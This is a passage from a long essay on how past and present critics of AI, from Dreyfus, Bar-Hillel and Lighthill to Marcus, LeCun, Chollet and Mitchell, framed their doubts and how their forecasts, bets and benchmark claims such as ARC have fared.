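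The neural networks behind today's AI are digital programs, which multiply and add numbers of limited precision. Their success at translation, riddles and distorted images refutes Dreyfus if he meant all digital computers, but supports him if he meant only symbolic AI, because engineers made rapid progress in these areas once they stopped trying to write the rules themselves. Even in the second case, he would still have been wrong about chess, where Deep Blue won with the kind of search he had criticised.

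Dreyfus might have defended the literal claim by using his own distinction between simulating a device and processing the same information as that device. He argued that the simulating computer processes only numbers that describe the device's physical state. He could have said that a digital chip only does arithmetic, while the network it simulates recognises the face. This might save his theory of how people think, but not his forecast that the machines would not be digital. He had considered simulating a brain in full physical detail, but a very crude imitation of connected nerve cells turned out to be able to do many of the same tasks.

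### Papert's rebuttal and a game of chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Two years later Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not predicting what later ones would do.

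Dreyfus was right about that sentence, but he had also used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that "the boundary may be near". Papert argued that this left him with two unattractive choices. If Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, Dreyfus's evidence had misled him about chess and might be misleading him about everything else. If the program was insignificant because it was not a world champion, the boundary lay beyond the ability of most people, and AI researchers had no reason to worry about it.

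Papert's criticism of how Dreyfus handled quantities has also held up. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation had room for no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus had claimed, for example, that a draughts program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. With about seven legal moves in each position, there are 7^20 sequences, or roughly 80 quadrillion, and a computer examining a million of them every second would need about 2,500 years. Papert also asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the small computers of the 1950s had failed, and larger machines later did so in several of the areas Dreyfus discussed.

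Papert also found errors in how Dreyfus used his sources. Dreyfus accused Simon of keeping silent about the difficulties of computer chess. But four months after the article Dreyfus complained about, Simon and his colleagues published another, which Dreyfus himself quoted, calling the existing programs "mediocre". Dreyfus also cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener's praise for the opening moves of chess programs, but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the programs went wrong they would "commit absurdities". These mistakes are good reasons to distrust Dreyfus as a historian of AI, but they have little bearing on his argument about context and ambiguity. Papert conceded that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programmers.

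Papert was no better at predicting which method would work. He thought intelligence came from having a lot of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, so he saw the main obstacles to an intelligent robot as a lack of money and talented people. He described two kinds of extremist: followers of Dreyfus, who thought the project impossible, and romantics, who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected machines that organised themselves. The romantics were closer to the method that eventually succeeded than Papert or Dreyfus was.

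### Dreyfus on neural networks

Dreyfus expanded his paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he revised in 1979 and again in 1992, under the title *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In the first edition he still described a non-formal area in which any attempt to program digital computers with "fully formed adult intelligence must fail". This wording does not rule out a machine that starts out like a child and learns, but he offered no such machine as a solution.

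Dreyfus's position changed in the 1980s, when neural networks became popular again. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that researchers had abandoned networks too hastily around 1970. They thought successful networks would show that intelligent behaviour does not require a formal theory of the world, as Dreyfus had argued all along. Researchers were mostly simulating these networks on digital computers, so he could hardly welcome them and still base his case against AI on the limits of digital hardware. By 1992 he was presenting his book as a study of a past period in AI, and his target was clearly symbolic AI. Muehlhauser's interpretation fits this later position well.

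He didn't expect networks to succeed easily, though. Any set of examples is compatible with many generalisations, and the brothers argued that a network would not generalise as people do unless it resembled a human brain in its size, structure and initial connections. To learn from its own experience as people do, it might also require human needs, desires and emotions, and a body that could be hurt. Today's language models have no such bodies and are built very differently from brains, yet they generalise well enough to hold a conversation on almost any subject. They also make some mistakes that no person would make, so the brothers' doubts about whether networks would resemble people have held up better than their doubts about what networks could do. Dreyfus died in 2017, before language models could write fluently at length.

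### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Dreyfus borrowed part of his argument about language from Bar-Hillel, who had far more experience of the work he was criticising. Bar-Hillel began research on machine translation at MIT in 1951, and a year later he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that by the end of 1958 the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about $3 million a year. He thought many of them were wrong to aim for fully automatic translation as good as an average qualified translator's.

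Bar-Hillel set out his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader of English knows at once that it means the enclosure here, and a translator must know this too, because most languages have different words for the two things. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

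Grammar doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun either way. The American mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had done much to start the field, thought the neighbouring words would settle the meaning if a computer looked at enough of them. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring knowledge that is not on the page. They know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen and small enough to fit inside a playpen. He also compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that only checked for "inkstand" would choose the writing pen both times and get the second sentence wrong.

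Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the computer the missing knowledge. He answered that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five and fewer than nine. People infer such facts when needed instead of storing each one. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might do the same, but said that nobody had a serious proposal for how. Macklovitch (1995) similarly notes that, in the box example, a translator needs to reason about the sizes of things as well as know them.

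The obstacle Bar-Hillel described was real. From 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his colleagues spent decades entering common-sense facts into a system called Cyc, which never became a good general translator. But Bar-Hillel's argument didn't justify his conclusion that no program could overcome the obstacle. It showed only that translation requires knowledge of the world and that nobody in 1960 knew how to give a machine enough of it.

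Bar-Hillel stated his conclusion with varying strength. Bar-Hillel (1953) said only that fully automatic, accurate translation was out of the question in the near future. In the main paper of 1960, he described his argument as "an almost full-fledged demonstration" that high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", which is an impossibility claim with a small reservation. Yet in the appendix he twice wrote of "the foreseeable future", which is a timeline claim. In the section on the MIT group, he made a claim about method, writing that machines would never translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". Bar-Hillel (1962) returned to the strongest version, reporting that a small but growing minority, himself included, were now quite certain that automatic translation would "never approach"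 the work of qualified people.

Bar-Hillel's exception for learning machines turned out to matter most. Current chatbots correctly translate his sentence about the box, which is famous enough to appear in their training data, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind. They learned what they needed to know about boxes and pens from enormous amounts of text, without being given an encyclopedia of facts in the form he imagined. For much ordinary prose in widely spoken languages, their translations are about as good as an average professional's, which was his standard. They are less reliable in languages with little written material.

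Bar-Hillel's 1953 forecast was the most accurate of all. He wrote that success would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that could learn, or both. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

Some of Bar-Hillel's practical advice was good and some was not. In 1960 he warned researchers not to expect too much of statistics, but statistical methods transformed machine translation from the late 1980s, and language models descend from them. He also warned that a smooth translation that is usually correct can be more dangerous than a clumsy one, because the reader gets no hint of where the mistakes are. He recommended that computers and human editors work together, and many professional translators now earn their living by correcting machine drafts.

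### Lighthill and the general-purpose robot

In 1966 an official American committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation research, according to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser cites. In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded much university research, asked Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI as a whole. He was a Cambridge mathematics professor known for his work on fluids.

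In his 1973 report, Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or guide missiles. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain. He thought both were worthwhile. Category B, the "bridge" between them, consisted mainly of building robots that were supposed to show general intelligence. He saw little except disappointment there, and he expected the other two categories to drift away from it towards more established sciences.

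Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. With about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, the next two moves can go about 900 ways, the next six about 729 million and the next ten about 590 trillion. A robot that plans by trying out sequences of actions has the same problem, which gets worse with every object added to its surroundings. A program that works well with a few toy blocks may therefore be useless in a kitchen. Lighthill thought programs avoided the explosion only when people gave them rules of thumb based on detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. If so, a series of narrow successes would never produce a general-purpose machine.

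He defended this opinion at the Royal Institution in London in May 1973, in a debate the BBC filmed for television. The proposition was that the general-purpose robot is "a mirage". His opponents were John McCarthy, Donald Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Michie led a group at Edinburgh whose robot could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

McCarthy's main reply, developed in a published review of the report, was that Lighthill's categories left out AI itself. McCarthy regarded AI as a science that studies how any system, human or mechanical, can solve problems and achieve goals, so in his view it did not need to be justified as a bridge between automation and brain research. He also wrote that "the combinatorial explosion problem has been recognized in AI from the beginning". That was true, and much early research on chess was an attempt to get round the problem, but Lighthill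 was right that the methods of 1973 coped with it only in narrow tasks.

He was wrong to think that people would have to supply the rules of thumb. In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a version of its go program that started with only the rules of the game and learned everything else, including which possible games it could ignore, by playing against itself. It soon won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

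According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used Lighthill's report as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities, and the money returned only in the 1980s. But the field did not collapse everywhere. The historian Nils Nilsson calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes" because government and industry were hoping for practical applications.

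Lighthill called the general-purpose robot a mirage, which left it unclear whether he thought it was impossible or only much further away than it looked. In 2026, robots for general household work are still much less capable than programs that write and translate. This gives some support to his forecast but little to his explanation, because engineers now worry at least as much about touch, dexterity and a shortage of training data as about the number of possible plans.

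## Critics of deep learning and language models

Dreyfus and Lighthill were mostly judging symbolic AI. Since 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, most AI research has relied on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Its best-known technical critics are Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper). Bender wants people to resist AI, but these four think machine intelligence is possible, and LeCun and Chollet have founded companies to build it. They mostly make method claims, and each thinks a different ingredient is missing.

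### Marcus on symbols

Marcus thinks deep learning lacks the ability to manipulate symbols. A symbolic rule such as x = y + 2 works for every value of y, including values nobody has tried before. A neural network learns from examples, so in his view it does well on cases that resemble its training data and badly on "outliers" that don't. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he wrote that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI.

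Marcus's most famous statement of the case is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine *Nautilus*. His examples include a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. He also cites a story given to GPT-3 in which a thirsty person adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, which the model continued with "drink it. You are now dead." In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. Marcus suspected that this was because the dungeons couldn't be memorised in advance.

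The title now looks wrong, since GPT-4 appeared a year later and progress has been rapid since then. The essay was more careful. Marcus wrote that researchers "may already be running into scaling limits", meaning that larger networks and more data might bring diminishing gains. He also fairly criticized the optimists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote that six years later deep learning had not replaced any radiologists.

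Marcus ended up with "some optimism about AI" in 2022, and he still expects it to succeed. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), he writes of the time "when true AGI does arrive" and says that even 10 to 20 years would not be long to prepare. The essay reproduces his summer 2025 list of things language models did badly, including counting letters, following the rules of chess and coping with unfamiliar situations. He said it "beggars belief" that engineers would solve all these problems within 24 to 36 months, which means by mid-2028 at the latest.

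One item on the list is already out of date. Marcus saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists and technologists at anything but menial work, such as completing lines of code. In September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, in which one of its systems settled a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. Other items have held up better. For example, chatbots still state falsehoods with great confidence.

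### Marcus's bets

Marcus has been unusually willing to bet on his opinions. In June 2022 he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa challenged Elon Musk to a bet after Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) accused Musk of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go. Two years later Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this too, as he describes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million.

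Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, set out ten tasks ranging from following the plot of a new film to writing Oscar-calibre screenplays.

| Bet | Terms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to Musk, 2022 | $500,000 that AGI will not arrive by 2029 | Musk did not accept |
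| Offer to Musk, 2024 | Up to $10 million that no AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Musk did not accept; Marcus would have won |
| Bet with Brundage, 2024 | Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Undecided |

The loser will donate to a charity that the winner chooses, giving $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Marcus if he has more than a one-in-eleven chance of winning, and for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure. Marcus could therefore accept it without thinking he would probably win, and the two men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

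Brundage's chances look better now than they did then. One task is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check, and OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in both forms. The test requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, so this proof is not quite enough. Another task is to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human help. The Navier–Stokes proof answers a famous question, but Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians say they aren't learning much from it. A judge could reasonably decide that the proof is Nobel-calibre but not paradigm-shifting.

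To win, Marcus needs AI to fail only three of the tasks, which include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and Pulitzer-calibre books. He could win because the judges dislike a machine's novels, even if AI succeeds at most of the tasks on which he based his criticism of deep learning.

### LeCun on world models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until about the end of 2025. He criticises language models, but not neural networks in general. He thinks AI still needs a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of the system's possible actions. A machine with one could simulate several plans, compare their results and choose the best. In a 2022 paper he proposed training networks to predict an abstract summary of what comes next in a video, so that they need not predict details such as the movement of every leaf.

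He doubts language models partly because he thinks text contains too little about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, for a total of about 10^14 bytes. That is roughly as much data as a large language model is trained on. But people who have been blind from birth reason as well as anyone, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most, although touch and movement may be.

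In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because everyone knows this but no text explains it. Anyone could test this claim, and by the following year ChatGPT was answering such questions correctly, so the information was in the text, at least indirectly.

#### The argument from compounding errors

LeCun's best-known argument concerns how language models write. They produce an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the answer somewhere from which it can no longer be correct. If every step carries this risk independently, the chance that n tokens in a row are all fine is

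(1 − e)^n.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct. At 500 tokens the chance is 0.7%, and at 1,000 it is about 0.004%. LeCun concluded in 2023 that language models that generate text one token at a time were doomed, and that only a major redesign could fix them.

The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions are doubtful. The assumption that errors are independent is the easiest to test. A model could make no errors on nine questions out of ten and get 10% of tokens wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 1%, but about 90% of its 1,000-token answers would be correct, because all the errors would fall in the other 10%. Real errors do cluster. Most tokens in a sentence are easy, and a few, such as the choice of method in a calculation, decide whether the answer is right.

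Clustering can also make matters worse, because a model that has made one mistake may make more that support it. This does not change the chance of a flawless answer, since the first mistake already ruled that out, but a long answer can go very badly wrong.

The formula also assumes that a model can never recover from an error. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of leaving the right track at each step and, once off it, a 10% chance per step of returning. As the answer gets longer, the chance of being on track approaches 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%.

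Checking helps even more. A 1,000-token task with a 1% error rate per token is almost certain to fail if attempted in one pass. If the work is divided into ten parts of 100 tokens, each attempt at a part succeeds 37% of the time. If a reliable checker lets the model try each part up to ten times, the chance of getting all ten parts right is about 90%. In practice, programmers' tests and proof-checking software serve as checkers. LeCun's worry is more justified where no reliable checker exists, as in writing a biography.

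Models have become much better at long tasks. Williams cites METR's finding that the software tasks AI can complete half the time have doubled in length every three to four months since 2024, with length measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Still, LeCun was partly right about how success declines as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that METR's earlier results fitted a constant chance of failure per minute fairly well. If that holds, an agent that finishes half of all eight-hour tasks will be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes. But the chance of failure per minute has kept falling, which LeCun's argument gave no reason to expect.

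Today's systems reason at length before answering, use tools and check their work, and he could reply that this is the redesign. But they still produce one token after another, and a longer chain of reasoning usually makes their answers more accurate, which would not happen if errors simply piled up.

LeCun still considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, as he told the *Financial Times* in January 2026. His new company, AMI Labs, is developing world models instead. He has often said that machines will one day surpass people in every domain. The slow progress of household robots fits his view that physical skill needs something language models lack, but it does not show that his world models will supply it.

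### Chollet and the ARC tests

Chollet, a former Google engineer, has done more than the other three to make his criticism measurable. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that engineers can give a system any level of skill at a particular task with enough training data, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. If one player learns a card game in ten hands and another needs ten million to play equally well, the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

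He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that show a pattern before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* explains that Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. One is recognising things that look alike, which deep learning does well. The other is recognising that two things follow the same rules even if they look different, which he thinks deep learning often fails to do. Making a network larger gives it more patterns to recognise but doesn't give it the second ability. He proposes a system that works out a new solution for each problem. A neural network would suggest promising pieces, and a search would assemble them into a short program.

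For several years the scores supported Chollet. GPT-4.5, a huge model, scored only about 10% on the original puzzles, while people scored above 95%. Chollet and his colleagues have since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 requires solvers to combine several rules, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The table compares early scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2, from the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

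| Test | Released | Early score | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 10% (GPT-4.5) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 0% (GPT-4.5) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% (best at launch) | 100% |

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, lasted about six months before a model came close to a perfect score. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was still 7.78% in early July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could carry its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% in the standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it writes. The best score in the standard harness was 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude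 Fable 5.2.

Before the launch, the foundation's staff expected people to keep learning the games in fewer moves than AI, even if AI eventually solved them. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Learning this efficiently is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence in 2019, at least within a game, though Astra had far more training beforehand than any player. *ARC Prize 2025*, a technical report that he co-wrote in January 2026, had described AI reasoning as still limited by what models already know, and the new games were meant to make such knowledge less useful.

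Chollet can fairly reply that AI improved by moving toward the methods he favoured. When OpenAI's o3 first did well on his puzzles in December 2024, he suggested that it searched through possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the task. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as calling this "natural language program search". Zeng and colleagues got about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by having existing models write each game's rules as a program, test it and use it to plan. Size has also mattered less than many people expected. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million adjustable numbers, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-4.5 had scored zero.

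In 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because language models had drawn so much attention away from other research. This harsher criticism is harder to defend, because systems built on language models now hold the top scores on all three of his tests.

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that success on its tests would not prove that AGI had arrived. In September it called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but not AGI, because the games are small and predictable, unlike the real world. This position is consistent, but the tests have a built-in bias. Their designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a low score on a new ARC test is little evidence of how AI compares with people in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that such a benchmark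 may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle more than general intelligence.

ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas. Chollet clearly expects machines to pass such tests eventually. His company, Ndea, is "entirely focused on developing and operationalizing AGI", according to its profile on the website of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups.

### Mitchell on abstraction

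Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI lacks human concepts and the ability to apply them by analogy. A person who understands "on top of" can use it for a book on a table, a team at the top of a league or someone on top of their work. She worries that a model may reach the right answer by using a pattern in the examples that is unrelated to the concept. It will then fail when the examples change in a way that no person would find troubling.

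She tests this by changing the examples. In one experiment, she and Martha Lewis used puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" They then shuffled the alphabet and asked similar questions about the new order. People did fairly well, but GPT models did much worse than before. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble with counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, not with analogy. They showed that GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people when it could write and run code.

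Mitchell's group also made a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles, each built around a basic concept such as "inside" or "above". In 2023 people solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved 33%. By October 2025 the best models matched people's accuracy on text versions of the puzzles. But when the group asked for the rule behind each answer, the models gave the intended rule less often than people did and relied more on superficial features. *PotARCin* (2026) similarly examines whether a model that has found a rule in the original ARC can reuse it in closely related problems.

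This criticism is better than a list of blunders because it predicts where a model should fail. The models' success on unseen ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 problems suggests that shortcuts are now less of a handicap than Mitchell expected, or that the models rely on them less. She does not claim that machines can never acquire human concepts. In her 2019 book on AI, she answers the question of when general AI will arrive with a joke by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, which assumes that it will arrive eventually: take your estimate, double it, triple it, quadruple it.

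### When "the method" moves

A critic can defend a claim about a method against almost any result if he is free to decide afterwards which method he meant. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't reach AGI. Much of it was, but the title and many of the examples were about deep learning in general, a much broader subject. Some of his predictions for 2029, listed on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, apply only to "pure LLMs" (large language models), with the caveat that "alternative architectures may do better".

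Marcus has also claimed some recent successes as support for his view. You On AI's *Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that systems that add reasoning steps and tools to a neural network have "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI", his name for hybrids. The claim has some merit. AlphaGo combined networks with a search algorithm, and many chatbots now use ordinary software for arithmetic. The top ARC entries are also hybrids. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one in which a language model writes, tests and revises programs, and attributes its high scores to a combination of many design choices.

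Marcus makes two separate claims, that intelligence requires symbols and that a neural network won't learn to use them well enough unless engineers build in the machinery for doing so. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 supports the first and counts against the second. While playing, it invented its own algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and plans. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, not in the separate experiment in which it could write and run code.

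Purely symbolic programs have also made progress. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built one that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it scored 31.53%, higher than either scored alone. This is evidence that hybrids can help, but the score is far below the 91.25% achieved by the system that won in 2026.

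*Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post, summarises his argument that some apparent progress comes from brittle fixes by human annotators. This is sometimes true, but like van Rooij and colleagues' appeal to poor testing, the argument could explain away any success. Chollet's private puzzles are a good safeguard, because annotators cannot patch a model's answers to questions they have never seen. The post also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts doubted that scaling current approaches would yield AGI.

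A claim about a method can be refuted only if the critic says beforehand which changes would count as a new method. If "pure" language models exclude tools, researchers can repeat the test without them. If they also exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results, the claim no longer covers any leading system and is little help in predicting what AI will do next. Marcus's bet with Brundage avoids this problem because it names tasks and allows any method. Marcus could therefore lose the bet and still be right about deep learning, if the system that did the tasks was a hybrid of the kind he had recommended.

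## Doubts about the date, and refusals to give one

Marcus, LeCun and Chollet all expect machines to match people one day. Critics who share that expectation can still reject the optimists' dates, either because they think success is clearly far off or because they think nobody knows when it will come. People often treat these positions as the same, though only the first is a forecast.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build AI far more capable than people, or whether it is even possible. He adds that if it is possible, it is "many, many key technical innovations away". But someone who doesn't know how to build a machine is badly placed to count the innovations it needs. Newport's reason is that larger language models won't be nearly enough. If this claim about method is right, at least one innovation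 is missing, but it doesn't follow that many are, or that they will take long.

The difference matters to anyone preparing for human-level machines, because only a critic who is confident that such machines are far off can tell a government not to expect them by 2040.

### Pierce's answer to McCarthy and Minsky

The clearest early refusal to predict came from John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Labs, who lectured at MIT in 1961. Muehlhauser reprints much of the discussion. Pierce first admitted that he was no expert on computers, then described what the programs of the day did badly. McCarthy replied that this was fair to present applications but that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false", because it was static and partly based on practices already obsolete. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy's points one by one.

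Minsky then offered some bets. He thought that a properly programmed IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. He even thought it possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. (A smartphone from 2015 does arithmetic about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.) Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. He said people enjoy talking about future events that nobody can prove won't happen. "As for me," he added, "I do not know what is going to happen."

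Pierce asked for a date, but did not say that Minsky would lose the bet. The request was reasonable, because without a date Minsky could never lose. By the time Pierce died in 2002, American post offices were using computers other than the 704 to read handwritten addresses.

His doubts about the distant future also did not stop him from judging the near future. He chaired the committee that dismissed machine translation's immediate prospects in 1966. A person can consistently rule out success in the next few years and be unsure about what happens later.

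It is hard to know how many of Pierce's contemporaries agreed with him. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications on AI contain nothing about how soon human-level machines might arrive. He suggests that researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about the subject than Simon and Minsky did. If so, the surviving predictions make researchers as a whole look more optimistic than they were.

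### McCarthy's 500 years

McCarthy had come closer to Pierce's position by 1977. He told a journalist that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He believed it would take "five to 500 years". A year later he reportedly gave the same range for domestic robots. The wide range was probably a change of mind, since the roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

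Unlike Pierce, McCarthy assumed that AI would eventually succeed and was uncertain only about when. His range runs from 1982 to 2477, and he did not say how likely he thought each part of it was. If he thought every year equally likely, his median was about 2229, and he gave success by 2027 only a 9% chance. If he thought every doubling of the wait equally likely, so that success was as probable in five to ten years as in 50 to 100, his median was 2027. Optimists and pessimists can therefore both quote him, but his range gives little support to either.

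The range did exclude something. Nothing could have arrived before 1982 if McCarthy was right, which contradicted Simon's forecast for 1980.

### Shannon's long distance

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, took part in the same 1961 discussion. He described a chart on which a friend, the mathematician Edward Moore, had arranged scientists by their opinion of computers. It ran from people who saw computers as glorified slide rules to people who thought computers were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly to the optimistic side of the middle. Shannon thought Pierce belonged almost exactly in the middle and called Pierce's position "very sound".

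Shannon accepted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. But he noted that the imitation might be very slow and would first require a full description of the brain, which nobody could give. He also pointed out how little the computers of 1961 resembled brains. They did one small operation at a time, and a single wrong connection usually caused errors, whereas a brain does many things at once and keeps working when parts of it fail.

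Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component would have an easily described job and a group of components would perform each function together. This describes a modern neural network well, except that today's networks run on ordinary digital chips. He expected engineers to have small enough parts within a decade, but warned that the design might be "very difficult for humans to invent". Dreyfus cited these remarks in 1965 to support his own case, but Shannon had said only that a different machine "may" be necessary.

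Shannon was more specific about time in a 1963 article, where he expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from programs that used rules of thumb. He thought simulated networks of nerve cells were important in the long run, but expected nothing spectacular from them within a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the nervous system. The largest simulations then had a few thousand cells, and he believed the human brain had ten billion (the true figure is about 86 billion). He was right about the networks, which produced nothing spectacular before 1983.

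When asked what people would do if machines became cleverer than humans and started to take over, Shannon wrote that this bridge was "a long way in the future" and that people might never have to cross it. His answer puts success far off, leaves open whether it will come, and is too vague to test, since 60 years may or may not be a long way. In the same article he warned that forecasts of technology are usually far too conservative, because people extend past trends in a straight line and cannot foresee sudden inventions, so they predict faster trains but not the aeroplane. His doubts about the next decade or two were therefore much firmer than his doubts about anything later.

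### The warning of 1984

After about 1973, few experts wrote that they expected human-level machines in the coming decades. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three from between 1971 and 1992, all based on when computers might equal the brain's processing power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow subject. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

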